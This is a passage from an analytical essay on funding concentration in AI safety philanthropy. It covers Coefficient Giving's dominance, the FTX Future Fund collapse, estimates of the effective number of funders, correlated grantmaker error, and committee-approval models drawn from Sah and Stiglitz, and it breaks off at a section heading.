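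The loss from the exits is hard to calculate, but it has an upper limit. Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its total giving, so the money went to other grants. If the abandoned work was twice as valuable per dollar as those grants, moving 5% of the budget lost value equivalent to 5% of the budget. If it was five times as valuable, the loss was 20%. These multiples come from Coefficient's estimate for AI safety, and nobody has shown that they apply to shrimp or digital minds. Money from other donors would reduce the loss, but the good it would have done elsewhere has to be subtracted from that reduction.

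Berger himself called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk and said that many of these fields needed more donors. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy had helped create the problem. He had spent years on projects meant to bring in other funders, including the SFF and Lightspeed Grants, a programme for distributing money quickly. He said Open Philanthropy declined to fund these projects and discouraged him from working on them. After six months of delays, he said, it told him it would pay only for his work on LessWrong, without asking what the other projects would cost.

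Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, questioned part of this, saying that it seemed natural for Tallinn to pay for these programmes because he was already giving through them, and that money from Open Philanthropy would not have made them more independent. Habryka answered that he had asked for development and running costs, not money to regrant, and that the aim was to create a service that would attract more donors. He accepted that leaving Tallinn to pay was not a crazy decision. He said the informal discouragement had mattered more, though much of it reached him in conversations with staff and people close to them.

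Moskovitz said he too wanted more funders and was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded Habryka. He accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time lost. When FTX began giving, he had felt that the field was on its way to having several large donors. After FTX collapsed, he became preoccupied with the problem again.

Habryka's account is one applicant's recollection, and a funder can have good reasons to refuse to cover a competitor's running costs. The SFF also survived the refusal. But if the account is even partly right, a dominant funder's misjudgment can delay the arrival of the funders who would have corrected it.

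Somebody in the same discussion proposed that Good Ventures give an independent regrantor a large endowment, so that critics could no longer blame Good Ventures for individual grants. Moskovitz had once suggested this himself, but his staff persuaded him that it wouldn't work. As an example, he said that he and Tuna had made a grant in San Francisco in 2019 to a group that later backed a controversial district attorney. Many residents held the couple responsible for the district attorney, although the grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for him. If donors are still held responsible for what regrantors do, some of the donors' limits will also apply to the regrantors' grants.

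### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, many of them in AI safety. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

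None of this depended on whether the grants were good. The fund had given budgets to dozens of regrantors, whose opinions of projects were at least partly independent, but all their money came from the same fortune. In the formula, r was close to 1 for whether the money existed, which turned out to be the question that mattered. Some grantees who had already been paid also had to worry that the exchange's creditors would demand the money back.

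The damage reached other funders, even though their money was separate. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the same areas while it worked out how much money was left for them. Moskovitz later said that having a second large foundation in the field had not protected his reputation, because outsiders treated him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

The risk of a funder failing is easier to quantify than the risk of it holding a bad theory about AI. If one funder supplies nearly all of a field's money and has a 2% chance of failing each year, the field has an 18% chance of losing almost all its funding over ten years. With two funders of equal size that fail independently at the same rate, the chance of losing both is about 3%, although the chance of losing at least one rises to 33%. The expected amount of money lost is the same, but the second funder makes it much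 less likely that experienced people all have to leave the field at once.

### A simulation with one central funder

AI safety has two cases to study, and we can't rerun them with a different funder. Philosophers of science have built models that allow this kind of experiment. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin simulated a scientific field funded entirely by one central body and varied how that body chose its grants.

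The model is a map divided into squares. Each square is a possible project, neighbouring squares are similar projects, and a square's height is the value of the project's result. Researchers work on grants that last from two to seven years. When a grant ends, the value of the project is added to the field's total. The researcher then tries to move to the best adjacent square and competes for a new grant with newcomers who start on random squares.

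Avin compared several ways of choosing among the applicants:

- An all-knowing funder picks the projects with the highest true value, as an ideal for comparison.
- Peer reviewers pick the best projects they can see, which are those within two squares of work that somebody has done or is doing.
- A lottery gives every applicant the same chance.
- The original researchers keep their money for good, and no newcomers enter.
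- A mixed method, which Avin calls triage, gives half the money to the best visible projects and holds a lottery for the other half among projects that reviewers can't see.

The two-square limit represents reviewers' dislike of novelty. It draws on a study by Boudreau and colleagues, who found that proposals' scores dropped steeply once more than 70% of their key terms were new to the literature.

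Each simulation ran for 50 years, and Avin averaged five runs for each method. On maps of 100 by 100 squares or more, the lottery and the mixed method usually produced more value than peer review, which kept sending people back to familiar parts of the map. The mixed method stayed ahead even when reviewers could see four or five squares away. One explanation, given in *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding*, is that a field needs people to develop established topics and people to look for new ones, but peer review mainly encourages the former.

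In some runs the map also changed over time. Finished projects lost their value, similar projects became less novel, and major discoveries created new hills elsewhere. On large maps, even the all-knowing funder then did no better than the lottery or the mixed method, because it knew only what projects were worth when it chose them.

Every run had one funder, so Avin did not compare one funder with several. The results concern the harm from a shared blind spot. They suggest that a dominant funder could reduce that harm on its own by funding some work that its reviewers would not pick. Adding funders would help less if they all consulted the same reviewers, because they would all miss the distant squares.

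Several of the model's simplifications favour the lottery. It assumes that all researchers are equally able, so choosing at random never wastes money on a weak one. It also gives no project a value below zero, so the worst is merely worthless. In AI safety, reviewers would have to remove harmful proposals before the draw, which would bring back some of their blind spots. Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model.

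### Does spreading research money produce more?

Studies of real grants mostly compare giving large sums to a few researchers with giving small sums to many. A dominant funder could do either, so these studies are only indirect evidence about how many funders a field needs.

Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, compared the grants of 12,720 researchers in Québec between 1998 and 2012 with their publications. Doubling a researcher's funding was associated with 14% to 25% more articles, depending on the field. When the team removed outliers, the range rose to between 32% and 90%, still less than double. The one exception was in natural sciences and engineering, where doubling funding was associated with more than twice as many highly cited papers after outliers were removed. This exception matters for AI safety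 because funders there often hope for a few great successes.

Most other studies agree with the main result. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers, 19 of which compared grant size with scientific performance. In 17 of these, larger grants brought no visible gain, worse results, or gains that shrank above some size. That threshold varied greatly. At one American institute, extra money made little difference to a laboratory above about $300,000, but at another, returns to a grant started to diminish only at about $4.5 million. Nobody has estimated such a threshold for AI safety organisations.

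Counting papers may miss new ideas, which take time to attract citations. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, tried to measure new ideas directly. They counted how often papers by recipients of about 183,000 Japanese grants in life science and medicine used keywords whose popularity was about to rise quickly. Researchers with larger grants used more of these keywords, but grants under 5 million yen a year produced the most of them per yen.

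That comparison probably overstates how productive small grants are. Ohniwa and colleagues divided everything a researcher published in the six years after a grant by the size of that grant. A small grant could therefore look extremely productive if the researcher also had a salary and several other sources of money.

Having many funders does not guarantee that they will choose different people. The Québec researchers' money came from more than 900 organisations, with six research councils supplying about half, yet in health and the social sciences about 20% of researchers received 80% of the money. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) found that Canadian researchers with grants from two federal councils were no more productive than those with money from only one. A second funder may therefore add little if it supports researchers the first already funds. Aagaard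 and colleagues cite one study in which papers with more varied funders received more citations, but that may be because well-regarded researchers find it easier to attract several funders.

The best evidence on shared error concerns researchers rather than funders. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) checked published claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity against a large set of automated experiments. Papers with authors in common agreed with each other 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. But when several papers supported a claim, it was more likely to hold up in the experiments if separate teams had written the papers. The odds of holding up were about six times as high for claims with the most independent support as for those with the least.

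Close colleagues agreed more often but were right less often. Other differences between topics may explain part of this gap, because the team did not assign researchers to communities at random. A grantmaker who hears the same opinion from five people who work together should still take the finding into account.

### What a large funder does better

A large funder can do things that a dozen small ones cannot, such as pay for a whole laboratory, employ specialists in narrow fields and promise money for several years. One reason *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives for concentrating money is that many scientists use telescopes, particle accelerators and databases that no small grant could buy. Groups may also need a certain size before their members learn much from one another. Giving more to proven researchers can be reasonable too, because past performance predicts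 future performance fairly well. These arguments favour large grants, but they favour a single large funder only if smaller funders can't combine their money.

A large funder also sees more of the field, so it knows which proposals overlap and may have learned something about an applicant that a new funder would miss. Splitting its budget among inexperienced funders would replace shared errors with a larger number of individual ones, at least at first.

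A dominant funder can also hedge against its own mistakes. Muehlhauser wrote that his team funded many people to develop and debate AI policies, and that these people often promoted different and sometimes nearly opposite policies. Open Philanthropy had paid hundreds of people who disagreed with it about basic questions, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe at all. Its own AI staff often disagreed about which grants to recommend, and they did not decide by majority vote. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) similarly recommends that public science funders build different methods and perspectives into their programmes so that separate groups check important facts. It cites DARPA, the American defence research agency, which starts several approaches to a problem and quickly drops the ones that fail.

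Hedging of this kind reduces the effect of individual staff members' errors, but not of limits that apply to all of them. In Open Philanthropy's early days, staff emailed Tuna to get a grant approved. They later made many decisions on their own, but Berger has said that some of these now reflect the views of Tuna and Moskovitz, who have become more involved again. If the donors' limits account for 20% of the error variance, variety among the staff cannot bring the standard deviation of the average error below 0.45.

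Open Philanthropy responded by helping other donors fund what Good Ventures would not. Muehlhauser reported in November 2024 that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists on global catastrophic risks. Over the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding. These donors made their own decisions and turned down most of its recommendations. Muehlhauser hoped that several funders as large as Good Ventures would eventually enter the field.

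How well this works is disputed even for a single area. Good Ventures had said that it was the wrong funder for some AI policy work on the political right. Muehlhauser argued that this should hardly affect anyone's plans, because millions of dollars were available from other donors and his team had spent years looking for good projects to recommend. He said the shortage was of projects. Habryka thought that Muehlhauser's team rarely met the people who could do this work, partly because of the funders' own earlier choices. Either explanation would lead to a short list of applicants. An open call run by a funder with no ties to Good Ventures would help to show which is right. If it drew strong applicants whom Open Philanthropy had never heard of, then Open Philanthropy's search had been missing people.

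## Counting how many independent funders there are

An open call run by a funder with no ties to Good Ventures is hard to arrange, because few funders lack such ties. Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026, has records of more than 800 funders of AI safety. Manifund's summary of the field lists only 13, and Manifund expects one of them to give more in 2026 than the other 12 combined. Several of those 12 also share donors, judges or advisers. Any estimate of how well the field can correct a mistake has to account for both the funders' unequal sizes and their ties.

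### How concentrated the money is

In November 2026, Manifund estimated how much each funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and would give in 2026. The less familiar funders are Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit; Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors for work mainly in Europe and Asia; the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which JueYan Zhang runs almost alone; Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt; and Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors consider the same applications and split the cost of projects they all like.

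| Funder | 2025, $M | Share | 2026, $M (expected) | Share | 2026 share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% | 0.292 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% | 0.018 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% | 0.012 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% | 0.003 |
| Astralis | no estimate | – | 100 | 5% | 0.003 |
| SFF | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% | 0.001 |
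| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% | 0.001 |
| AISTOF | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 0.000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% | 0.000 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 1% | 33 | 2% | 0.000 |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | | 0.330 |

The last column is for working out the effective number of funders, which is the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same concentration. If funder i supplies a share sᵢ of the money,

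effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … ).

If four funders each have a quarter of the money, the squares of their shares add up to a quarter, so the effective number is four, which matches the actual number. If one of eleven funders has 90% of the money and the other ten have 1% each, the squares add up to 0.811 and the effective number is 1.2.

For 2026 the squared shares add up to 0.330, so the effective number of funders is 3.0. For 2025 Coefficient's squared share is 0.522 and everyone else's add 0.019, so the effective number is 1 / 0.541, or 1.85. The effective number rose between the two years even though Coefficient more than doubled its giving.

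Even the first decimal place of the effective number is doubtful. Manifund's estimates from the summer of 2026 would have given 2.7 instead of 3.0, and the small difference is the net result of larger changes in opposite directions. Manifund had first estimated Longview's total for the year at about $350 million, by doubling the six-month rise from $89 million to $266 million shown on Longview's website. It later used $200 million, the target Longview had given in hiring materials that have since been taken down. That change alone would have lowered the effective number to 2.4. Adding Astralis brought it back to 2.7, and higher figures for the SFF, Lightcone Commons and several smaller funders raised it to 3.0.

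The OpenAI Foundation affects the count more than any of these changes. Its $250 million is a guess based on unpublished grants that the foundation said in June it was finalising. Without that money, the effective number of funders for 2026 is 2.4, so about half of the apparent improvement since 2025 depends on grants that nobody outside the foundation can check.

Some dollars are counted twice. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes its own grants. Manifund doesn't think this double counting changes the overall picture, and it can't change it much when one funder provides 54% of the money.

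Yearly totals are also less comparable than they look, because a commitment counts in full in the year the funder makes it. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, slightly more than in all of 2025. Grantees will spend much of the August money in later years.

Manifund's largest omission is money from AI companies and governments. It doesn't count what the companies spend on their own safety teams, and it leaves out most public programmes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has joined with governments, companies and foundations to put together £27 million for alignment research. Including this money would raise the effective number of funders for technical research. It would add little to the funding options of a group whose job is to criticise AI companies, since the companies are unlikely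 to pay for that and the group might not want them to.

Readers can download the grants in Trace and calculate funders' shares for one kind of work at a time. *Announcing Trace* explains that Manifund included rough estimates where funders publish nothing, because it thinks guesses are more helpful than blanks. Manifund also warns that AI assigned most of the labels for kinds of work and that some may be wrong. The twenty largest grants in a narrow area are worth checking by hand.

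### Three funders or forty?

The effective number measures how much the field depends on a few decisions about large sums. It is the wrong value for N in the formula for the unilateralist's curse, where N is the number of people who would read a proposal and could fund it alone. A funder with 0.4% of the money barely affects the effective number but can fund a harmful $50,000 project as easily as Coefficient can.

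The SFF has about 40 people, called Speculators, each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants. If all 40 separately judged the same small proposal, each could approve it alone, and its true value were −2 in the earlier table, the chance that at least one would approve it would be about 60%. The Speculators' combined budget of about $20 million is around 1% of the money Manifund expects in 2026.

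So a field can have three funders able to correct a mistake about a $20 million laboratory and forty or more able to make a mistake about a $50,000 outreach campaign. Adding small funders would raise the second number and hardly change the first.

### Correcting for errors that funders share

Even three is too high if the funders tend to be wrong about the same things. The shared-error formula, which described one funder making many grants, also works for many funders judging one project. Let r now be the part of the error variance that all N funders have in common. The variance of their average error is

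r + (1 − r)/N.

With n fully independent funders it would be 1/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent funders that would average out errors equally well:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

For ten funders with r = 0.5, this is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent funders. A hundred funders with the same r are equivalent to 1.98, and the number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2. If the ten funders shared only a quarter of their error variance (r = 0.25), they would be equivalent to 3.1. Making ten existing funders less alike can therefore raise the number more than adding ninety with the same r.

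Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent information sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can drop very quickly. Their model lets sources differ in accuracy and in how closely they are related. The version here assumes that every pair of funders is equally correlated, which is false but makes the calculation easier.

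The formula also works for funders of different sizes, if each funder's error counts in proportion to its money. N is then the effective number from the previous calculation. With r = 0.5, the 3.0 effective funders of 2026 become 1.5, and the 1.85 of 2025 become 1.3. With r = 0.25, the 2026 figure is 2.0.

Nobody seems to have measured r for AI safety funders. To do so, several of them would have to score the same proposals before discussing them, wait a few years, and compare each score with how the project turned out. They would then check whether their errors tend to go in the same direction. Agreement between the scores isn't enough to show this, since two good judges will often agree because both are right.

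There are signs that r is well below 1 even among people judging for the same donor. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its twelve judges into three groups. The main group recommended $1.42 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for dangerous DNA, while another group recommended $77,000. For PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, the main group recommended $12,000 and the other group about $1 million. These amounts exaggerate the disagreement, because once one group has funded a project well, the others see less value in giving it more. They also measure differences of opinion rather than errors. Still, a donor relying on just one of these groups would have made very different grants depending on which it chose.

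### Why funders make the same mistakes

Shared donors are the easiest link between funders to trace. The SFF's 2025 round distributed only Jaan Tallinn's money. In the 2026 round, Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29.0 million, so Moskovitz supplies 46% of a fund that many grantees consider their alternative to Coefficient. Both men also planned to give through Lightcone Commons. Its launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), listed $10 million from Tallinn, if others matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round.

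Regrouping the 2026 figures by donor lowers the effective number only from 3.0 to 2.9, because Coefficient is so large that another $34 million from the same fortune barely changes the result. The effect on a single grantee can be much bigger. An organisation that gets half its budget from Coefficient and half from the SFF could lose about three-quarters of its income if Moskovitz stopped giving, even though it may appear to have two supporters.

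The judgments behind those two grants are more separate than the money. Coefficient's staff choose its grants, while the SFF's part-time judges advise Moskovitz on the rest. Longview and Astralis, by contrast, each have many donors, none of whom could force the organisation to close by leaving, but one group of staff decides which projects those donors hear about. It makes sense to count funders twice, by donor to assess the risk that money will disappear and by judge to assess the risk of a wrong belief about what works.

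Counting judges instead of funds considerably reduces the number of independent funders in some parts of the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both judged for the SFF in 2025 and evaluate for Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh ran the Long-Term Future Fund, manages the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, advises the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates for Lightcone Commons. If Parikh misjudges a project, the same mistake could affect its chances at all four. Zhang, who runs AISTOF, is also on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme with Ajeya Cotra, who used to lead work on AI safety at Coefficient.

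Coefficient's influence on other donors is the largest example of shared advice. A member of its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it was advising dozens of other AI safety funders in 2026, some with billions of dollars to give. Such donors often turn down the grants recommended to them, as those advised by Muehlhauser's team did in 2024. But if Coefficient's staff never come across a project, or reject it before passing it on, the donors they advise may never hear of it, even if they judge the projects they do see independently.

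Staff also move between funders. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. One move proves little, and a new hire could bring a view that the employer lacked. Still, a table that lists Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation separately overstates how independently their programmes developed.

Funders are also less independent when they rely on other people's evaluations. On Lightcone Commons, funders can see every application and almost every evaluation before they commit any money. Evaluators decide who sees their work, but the platform's organisers encourage them to share it. The organisers have also imported applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, a smaller grants programme. Sharing improves each funder's judgment by providing facts it would not have found alone, but it also spreads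 confident mistakes to everyone who reads them. A funder can limit this risk and keep most of the benefit by recording its own score before reading the others' evaluations.

Time pressure makes that discipline hard. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) described judging more than 200 applications in the SFF's 2026 round, for which the organisers suggest 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spends far longer, sometimes several times the suggested amount, and still felt short of time. A judge with nine minutes will naturally rely on an applicant's reputation or on notes that others have already written. Lightcone Commons lets its evaluators ignore applications outside the areas they know. Each project may then get fewer opinions, but more of them will come from people who have examined it.

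Mowshowitz also warned wealthy newcomers against giving their money to large regranting bodies, which in his view are bureaucratic, cautious and prone to correlated mistakes. He has a financial interest in the alternative he prefers, Lightcone Commons, because its evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. His warning about correlated mistakes also applies to Lightcone Commons, as long as so many of its evaluators have worked together before.

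Some of the correlation has no organisational cause. Manifund noticed when it compiled its first figures in the summer of 2026 that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that the growing fame of AI had brought in little money from people new to the field. People who joined the same small movement years ago have often read the same essays and learned to worry about the same scenarios. The expected new donors may have something else in common, since much of their wealth is in the shares of AI companies. A German investor's €50 million GTR AI Safety Fund, launched in September 2026, might lower r, although its early grantees include Apollo Research, which other funders already support.

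### Could another funder take over?

An organisation worried about losing its largest grant can ask whether another funder could become its main supporter before its cash runs out. This is a more direct and useful test than averages for the whole field. A funder can ask each of its grantees the same question. If most of them could not replace it in time, it is a dominant funder by definition, whatever its share of the money.

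The test uses the amount the main funder gives each year and the number of months the grantee could survive without that money. A funder counts if it supports this kind of work, makes grants of that size, has no legal or reputational reason to refuse, and could decide in time. Funders whose money comes from the same donor don't count.

The four largest funders after Coefficient account for about three-quarters of the 2026 money that doesn't come through it, but none of them takes open applications for AI safety work. The OpenAI Foundation has no application process, Longview had no open calls in November 2026, Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic gives an email address but doesn't answer most proposals. A grantee that has never met their staff shouldn't count on them in an emergency.

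Other funders are too slow to count for an organisation that needs money soon. The SFF closed applications for its 2026 main round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, so an organisation with four months of cash would have needed a Speculator's grant to survive until then. Lightcone Commons took about two months to reach recommendations in its first round and hopes to hold a round every month.

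Individuals and new projects have the most alternatives. BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in days and on grants of up to $200,000 in a few weeks. Manifund, Lightcone Commons, the SFF's Speculators and the Transformative AI Fund also make grants of this size. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* points out that many institutions don't. But the number of funders can overstate an applicant's options. The grantmaking.ai programme received 581 applications for its first $1 million and funded 33, fewer than 6%. And in September 2026 Coefficient handed its grants for people changing careers to BlueDot, along with money to pay for them, so an applicant who goes from Coefficient to BlueDot is assessed by a different grantmaker but still depends on Coefficient's money.

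An organisation with many funders can still depend on one far more than on the rest. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the SFF among the backers of FAR.AI, a technical research group. In its 2025 round, the SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, equal to about 3% of that total, and $719,000 of this depended on other donors giving too. The largest recommendation in that round was about $2 million. Grants of that size could sustain a small team or help a large one through a bad quarter, but the SFF could not take over a laboratory's funding at that scale.

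The biggest technical grants fail the test on size alone. Redwood Research's new grant is more than $35 million a year, over half of what the SFF will distribute to everyone in 2026, and Macroscopic's largest grants are $15 million. Resolution is a harder case. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient is the only funder at first, and Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results. It should have time to look for them, but matching the whole grant would take 80% of Longview's expected giving for 2026 or 64% of the OpenAI Foundation's. Generous grants create this problem because a group that three medium-sized donors could once have supported may need more than they can give after it triples in size.

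For policy work, the obstacle is often the source of the money. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in…*, a December 2024 post, noted that many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation, and that foundations can't contribute to political campaigns. Adding foundations therefore won't help campaigns, for which only individual donors can pass the test. Think tanks outside the United States have better prospects now than in 2024. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, for example, has had money from both Astralis and the SFF.

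According to the same post, Open Philanthropy mostly considered agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, to be below its funding bar. Tallinn may be the funder who is hard to replace in this area. In its 2025 round, the SFF recommended grants from his money to several agent foundations groups, including $244,000 to the Agent Foundations Field Network. If he lost interest, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in AI safety, would be unlikely to replace his funding.

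Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. When the amounts were smaller, some people argued, reasonably, that outsiders overestimated its reach in technical research. When it was still Open Philanthropy, its website at one point listed only two technical grantmakers, and one rough estimate put its technical grants at $50 million a year. Much of its money went to training and policy instead, and the AI companies were the other main employers of safety researchers.

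A good technical researcher who loses a grant can often find a well-paid job at an AI company, an option that few policy analysts have. But the job may not keep the researcher's project going. A team that checks a company's safety claims would lose its independence if it joined that company, so the company doesn't count as a replacement funder for that work.

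## Choosing the number of funders and the number of approvals

A funder who can act alone may fund a good project that the others missed, or a harmful one that they rightly refused. Choosing the number of funders therefore means weighing the risk of missing good projects against the risk of funding harmful ones, a calculation economists first made in the 1980s. Sah and Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared ways of organizing judges who share a goal but see different evidence and sometimes err. In what they call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one judge accepts it, while in a hierarchy every judge must accept it. A committee lies in between, requiring a set number of approvals.

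To compare these arrangements, suppose each funder approves a good project with probability 0.7 and a harmful one with probability 0.2, and the funders' errors are independent. Nine in ten proposals are good and the rest are harmful. A good project that goes ahead is worth 1 and a harmful one is worth −L, so if L is 20, a harmful project does twenty times as much damage as a good one does good. Funders with perfect judgment would back every good project and no harmful ones, for an average value of 0.9 per proposal. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones for AI safety.

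### Two funders who disagree

Let g be the chance that a funder approves a good project and h the chance that it approves a harmful one. If either of two funders can fund a project alone, a good project goes ahead with probability g(2 − g) and a harmful one with probability h(2 − h). If both must approve, the probabilities are g² and h². In the example, requiring one approval lets through 91% of good projects and 36% of harmful ones, while requiring two lets through 49% and 4%.

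The two rules give the same result whenever the funders agree. They differ only when one funder approves and the other refuses, so the choice depends on whether the projects that split the funders are worth having on average. If a is the share of proposals that are good, one yes is the better rule when

a × g(1 − g) > (1 − a) × L × h(1 − h).

Out of 1,000 proposals, the two funders disagree about 378 good projects and 32 harmful ones. Requiring only one approval is therefore better than requiring both if the harm from a harmful project is less than about 12 times the benefit of a good one. One approval is enough at L = 5, but at L = 20 both funders should have to approve.

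A field could also let one of the two funders make every decision. At L = 20, this is worth 0.23 per proposal, compared with 0.10 if either funder can fund a proposal alone and 0.36 if both must agree. The single funder's result is always halfway between the other two, so it is never the best of the three.

Li and Hai (2026) prove the same for groups of any size in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. Suppose three of five members approve a project. The group would accept it under rules that require one, two or three approvals, but not four or five. The share of rules that accept a project always equals the share of members who approve it, which on average is the chance that a lone member would approve it. So at least one rule does at least as well as a lone member, even if the members tend to make the same mistakes. This counts against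 solving the unilateralist's curse by handing all decisions to one funder, provided that the funders have similar judgment and reviews cost little.

### Adding funders when one yes is enough

With N funders who can each act alone, the average value of a proposal is

a(1 − (1 − g)^N) − (1 − a)L(1 − (1 − h)^N).

| Funders | Good projects that go ahead | Harmful projects that go ahead | Value at L = 1 | Value at L = 5 | Value at L = 20 |
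|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 0.610 | 0.530 | 0.230 |
| 2 | 91% | 36% | 0.783 | 0.639 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 97% | 49% | 0.827 | 0.632 | −0.100 |
| 4 | 99% | 59% | 0.834 | 0.598 | −0.288 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 67% | 0.831 | 0.562 | −0.447 |

The best number of funders is four at L = 1, two at L = 5 and one at L = 20. Each additional funder adds fewer good projects because the earlier funders have already funded most of them. Out of 1,000 proposals, the second funder adds 189 good projects and 16 harmful ones. The fourth adds 17 good and 10 harmful, and the fifth adds 5 good and 8 harmful. If L is above about 31, even one funder with this level of judgment does more harm than good.

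*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that part of this pattern is general. The best number of members in a polyarchy rises as the mix of proposals improves and falls as reviews become more expensive. In a hierarchy, the best number of levels falls as the mix improves.

### Keeping five funders and raising the bar

The table seems to favour having very few funders when harmful projects are costly. But it assumes that one yes is always enough. Suppose instead that there are n funders and a project needs k approvals. If each funder approves it with probability p, the chance that it goes ahead is

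the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j funders out of n. For five funders, this gives:

| Approvals needed | Good projects that go ahead | Harmful projects that go ahead | Value at L = 1 | Value at L = 5 | Value at L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 67% | 0.831 | 0.562 | −0.447 |
| 2 | 97% | 26% | 0.846 | 0.741 | 0.347 |
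| 3 | 84% | 6% | 0.747 | 0.724 | 0.637 |
| 4 | 53% | 0.7% | 0.475 | 0.472 | 0.462 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.03% | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.151 |

With five funders, requiring two approvals is best at L = 1 and L = 5, and requiring three is best at L = 20. At L = 5, the two-approval rule achieves 0.741, while a one-approval rule achieves at most 0.639 with any number of funders. At L = 20, the three-approval rule achieves 0.637, compared with at most 0.230 for a one-approval rule. In this example, requiring more approvals therefore works better than reducing the number of funders. A field that goes from five funders to one loses four opinions about every project. If it keeps all five and requires three approvals, it funds 84% of good projects and 6% of harmful ones, compared with 70% and 20% for a single funder.

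*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) describes the best rule as requiring the smallest number of approvals at which a project with exactly that many is worth backing on average. In the example, only 38% of the projects approved by exactly one of the five funders are good, or about 0.6 good projects for each harmful one. The ratio rises to 5.8 with exactly two approvals and 54 with exactly three. Two approvals are therefore best when L, the harm from a harmful project divided by the benefit of a good one, is between about 0.6 and 5.8. Three are best when L is between 5.8 and 54, and all five only when it is above about 500.

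Sah also gives a formula. Let b = (1 − a)L/a, u = g/h and v = (1 − g)/(1 − h). The best number of approvals is the smallest whole number above

K = (ln b − n ln v) / (ln u − ln v),

unless that falls outside the range from one to n. With five funders, K is 1.93 at L = 5 and 2.55 at L = 20, which gives two and three approvals. With ten funders, K is 4.1 at L = 5, so the best rule is five approvals, and the value rises to 0.84. Sah and Stiglitz find, using an approximation, that the best number of approvals grows with the size of the group, but by less than one for each new member. A simple majority is exactly right only in special cases, such as when funders make both errors equally often and a randomly chosen proposal is worth nothing on average.

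The extreme rules are best only at extreme values of L. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a short theoretical paper from 2001, similarly concludes that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually not the best structure available to an organisation.

Funders who don't want to coordinate can get part of the benefit on their own by requiring more than one member of staff to approve each grant. Sah and Stiglitz analyse a polyarchy made up of hierarchies, in which any of m organisations can accept a project but each needs n of its own people to agree. If each person approves with probability p, the chance of acceptance is 1 − (1 − p^n)^m. If two foundations each required two approvals, and their staff judged as well as the funders in the example, together they would back 74% of good projects and 8% of harmful ones, both better than one judge. At L = 20 this is worth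 0.51, compared with 0.10 if one person decides at each foundation. At L = 5 the two arrangements are worth almost the same. Colleagues probably share more errors than strangers do, so the real gain would be smaller.

### What the higher bar requires

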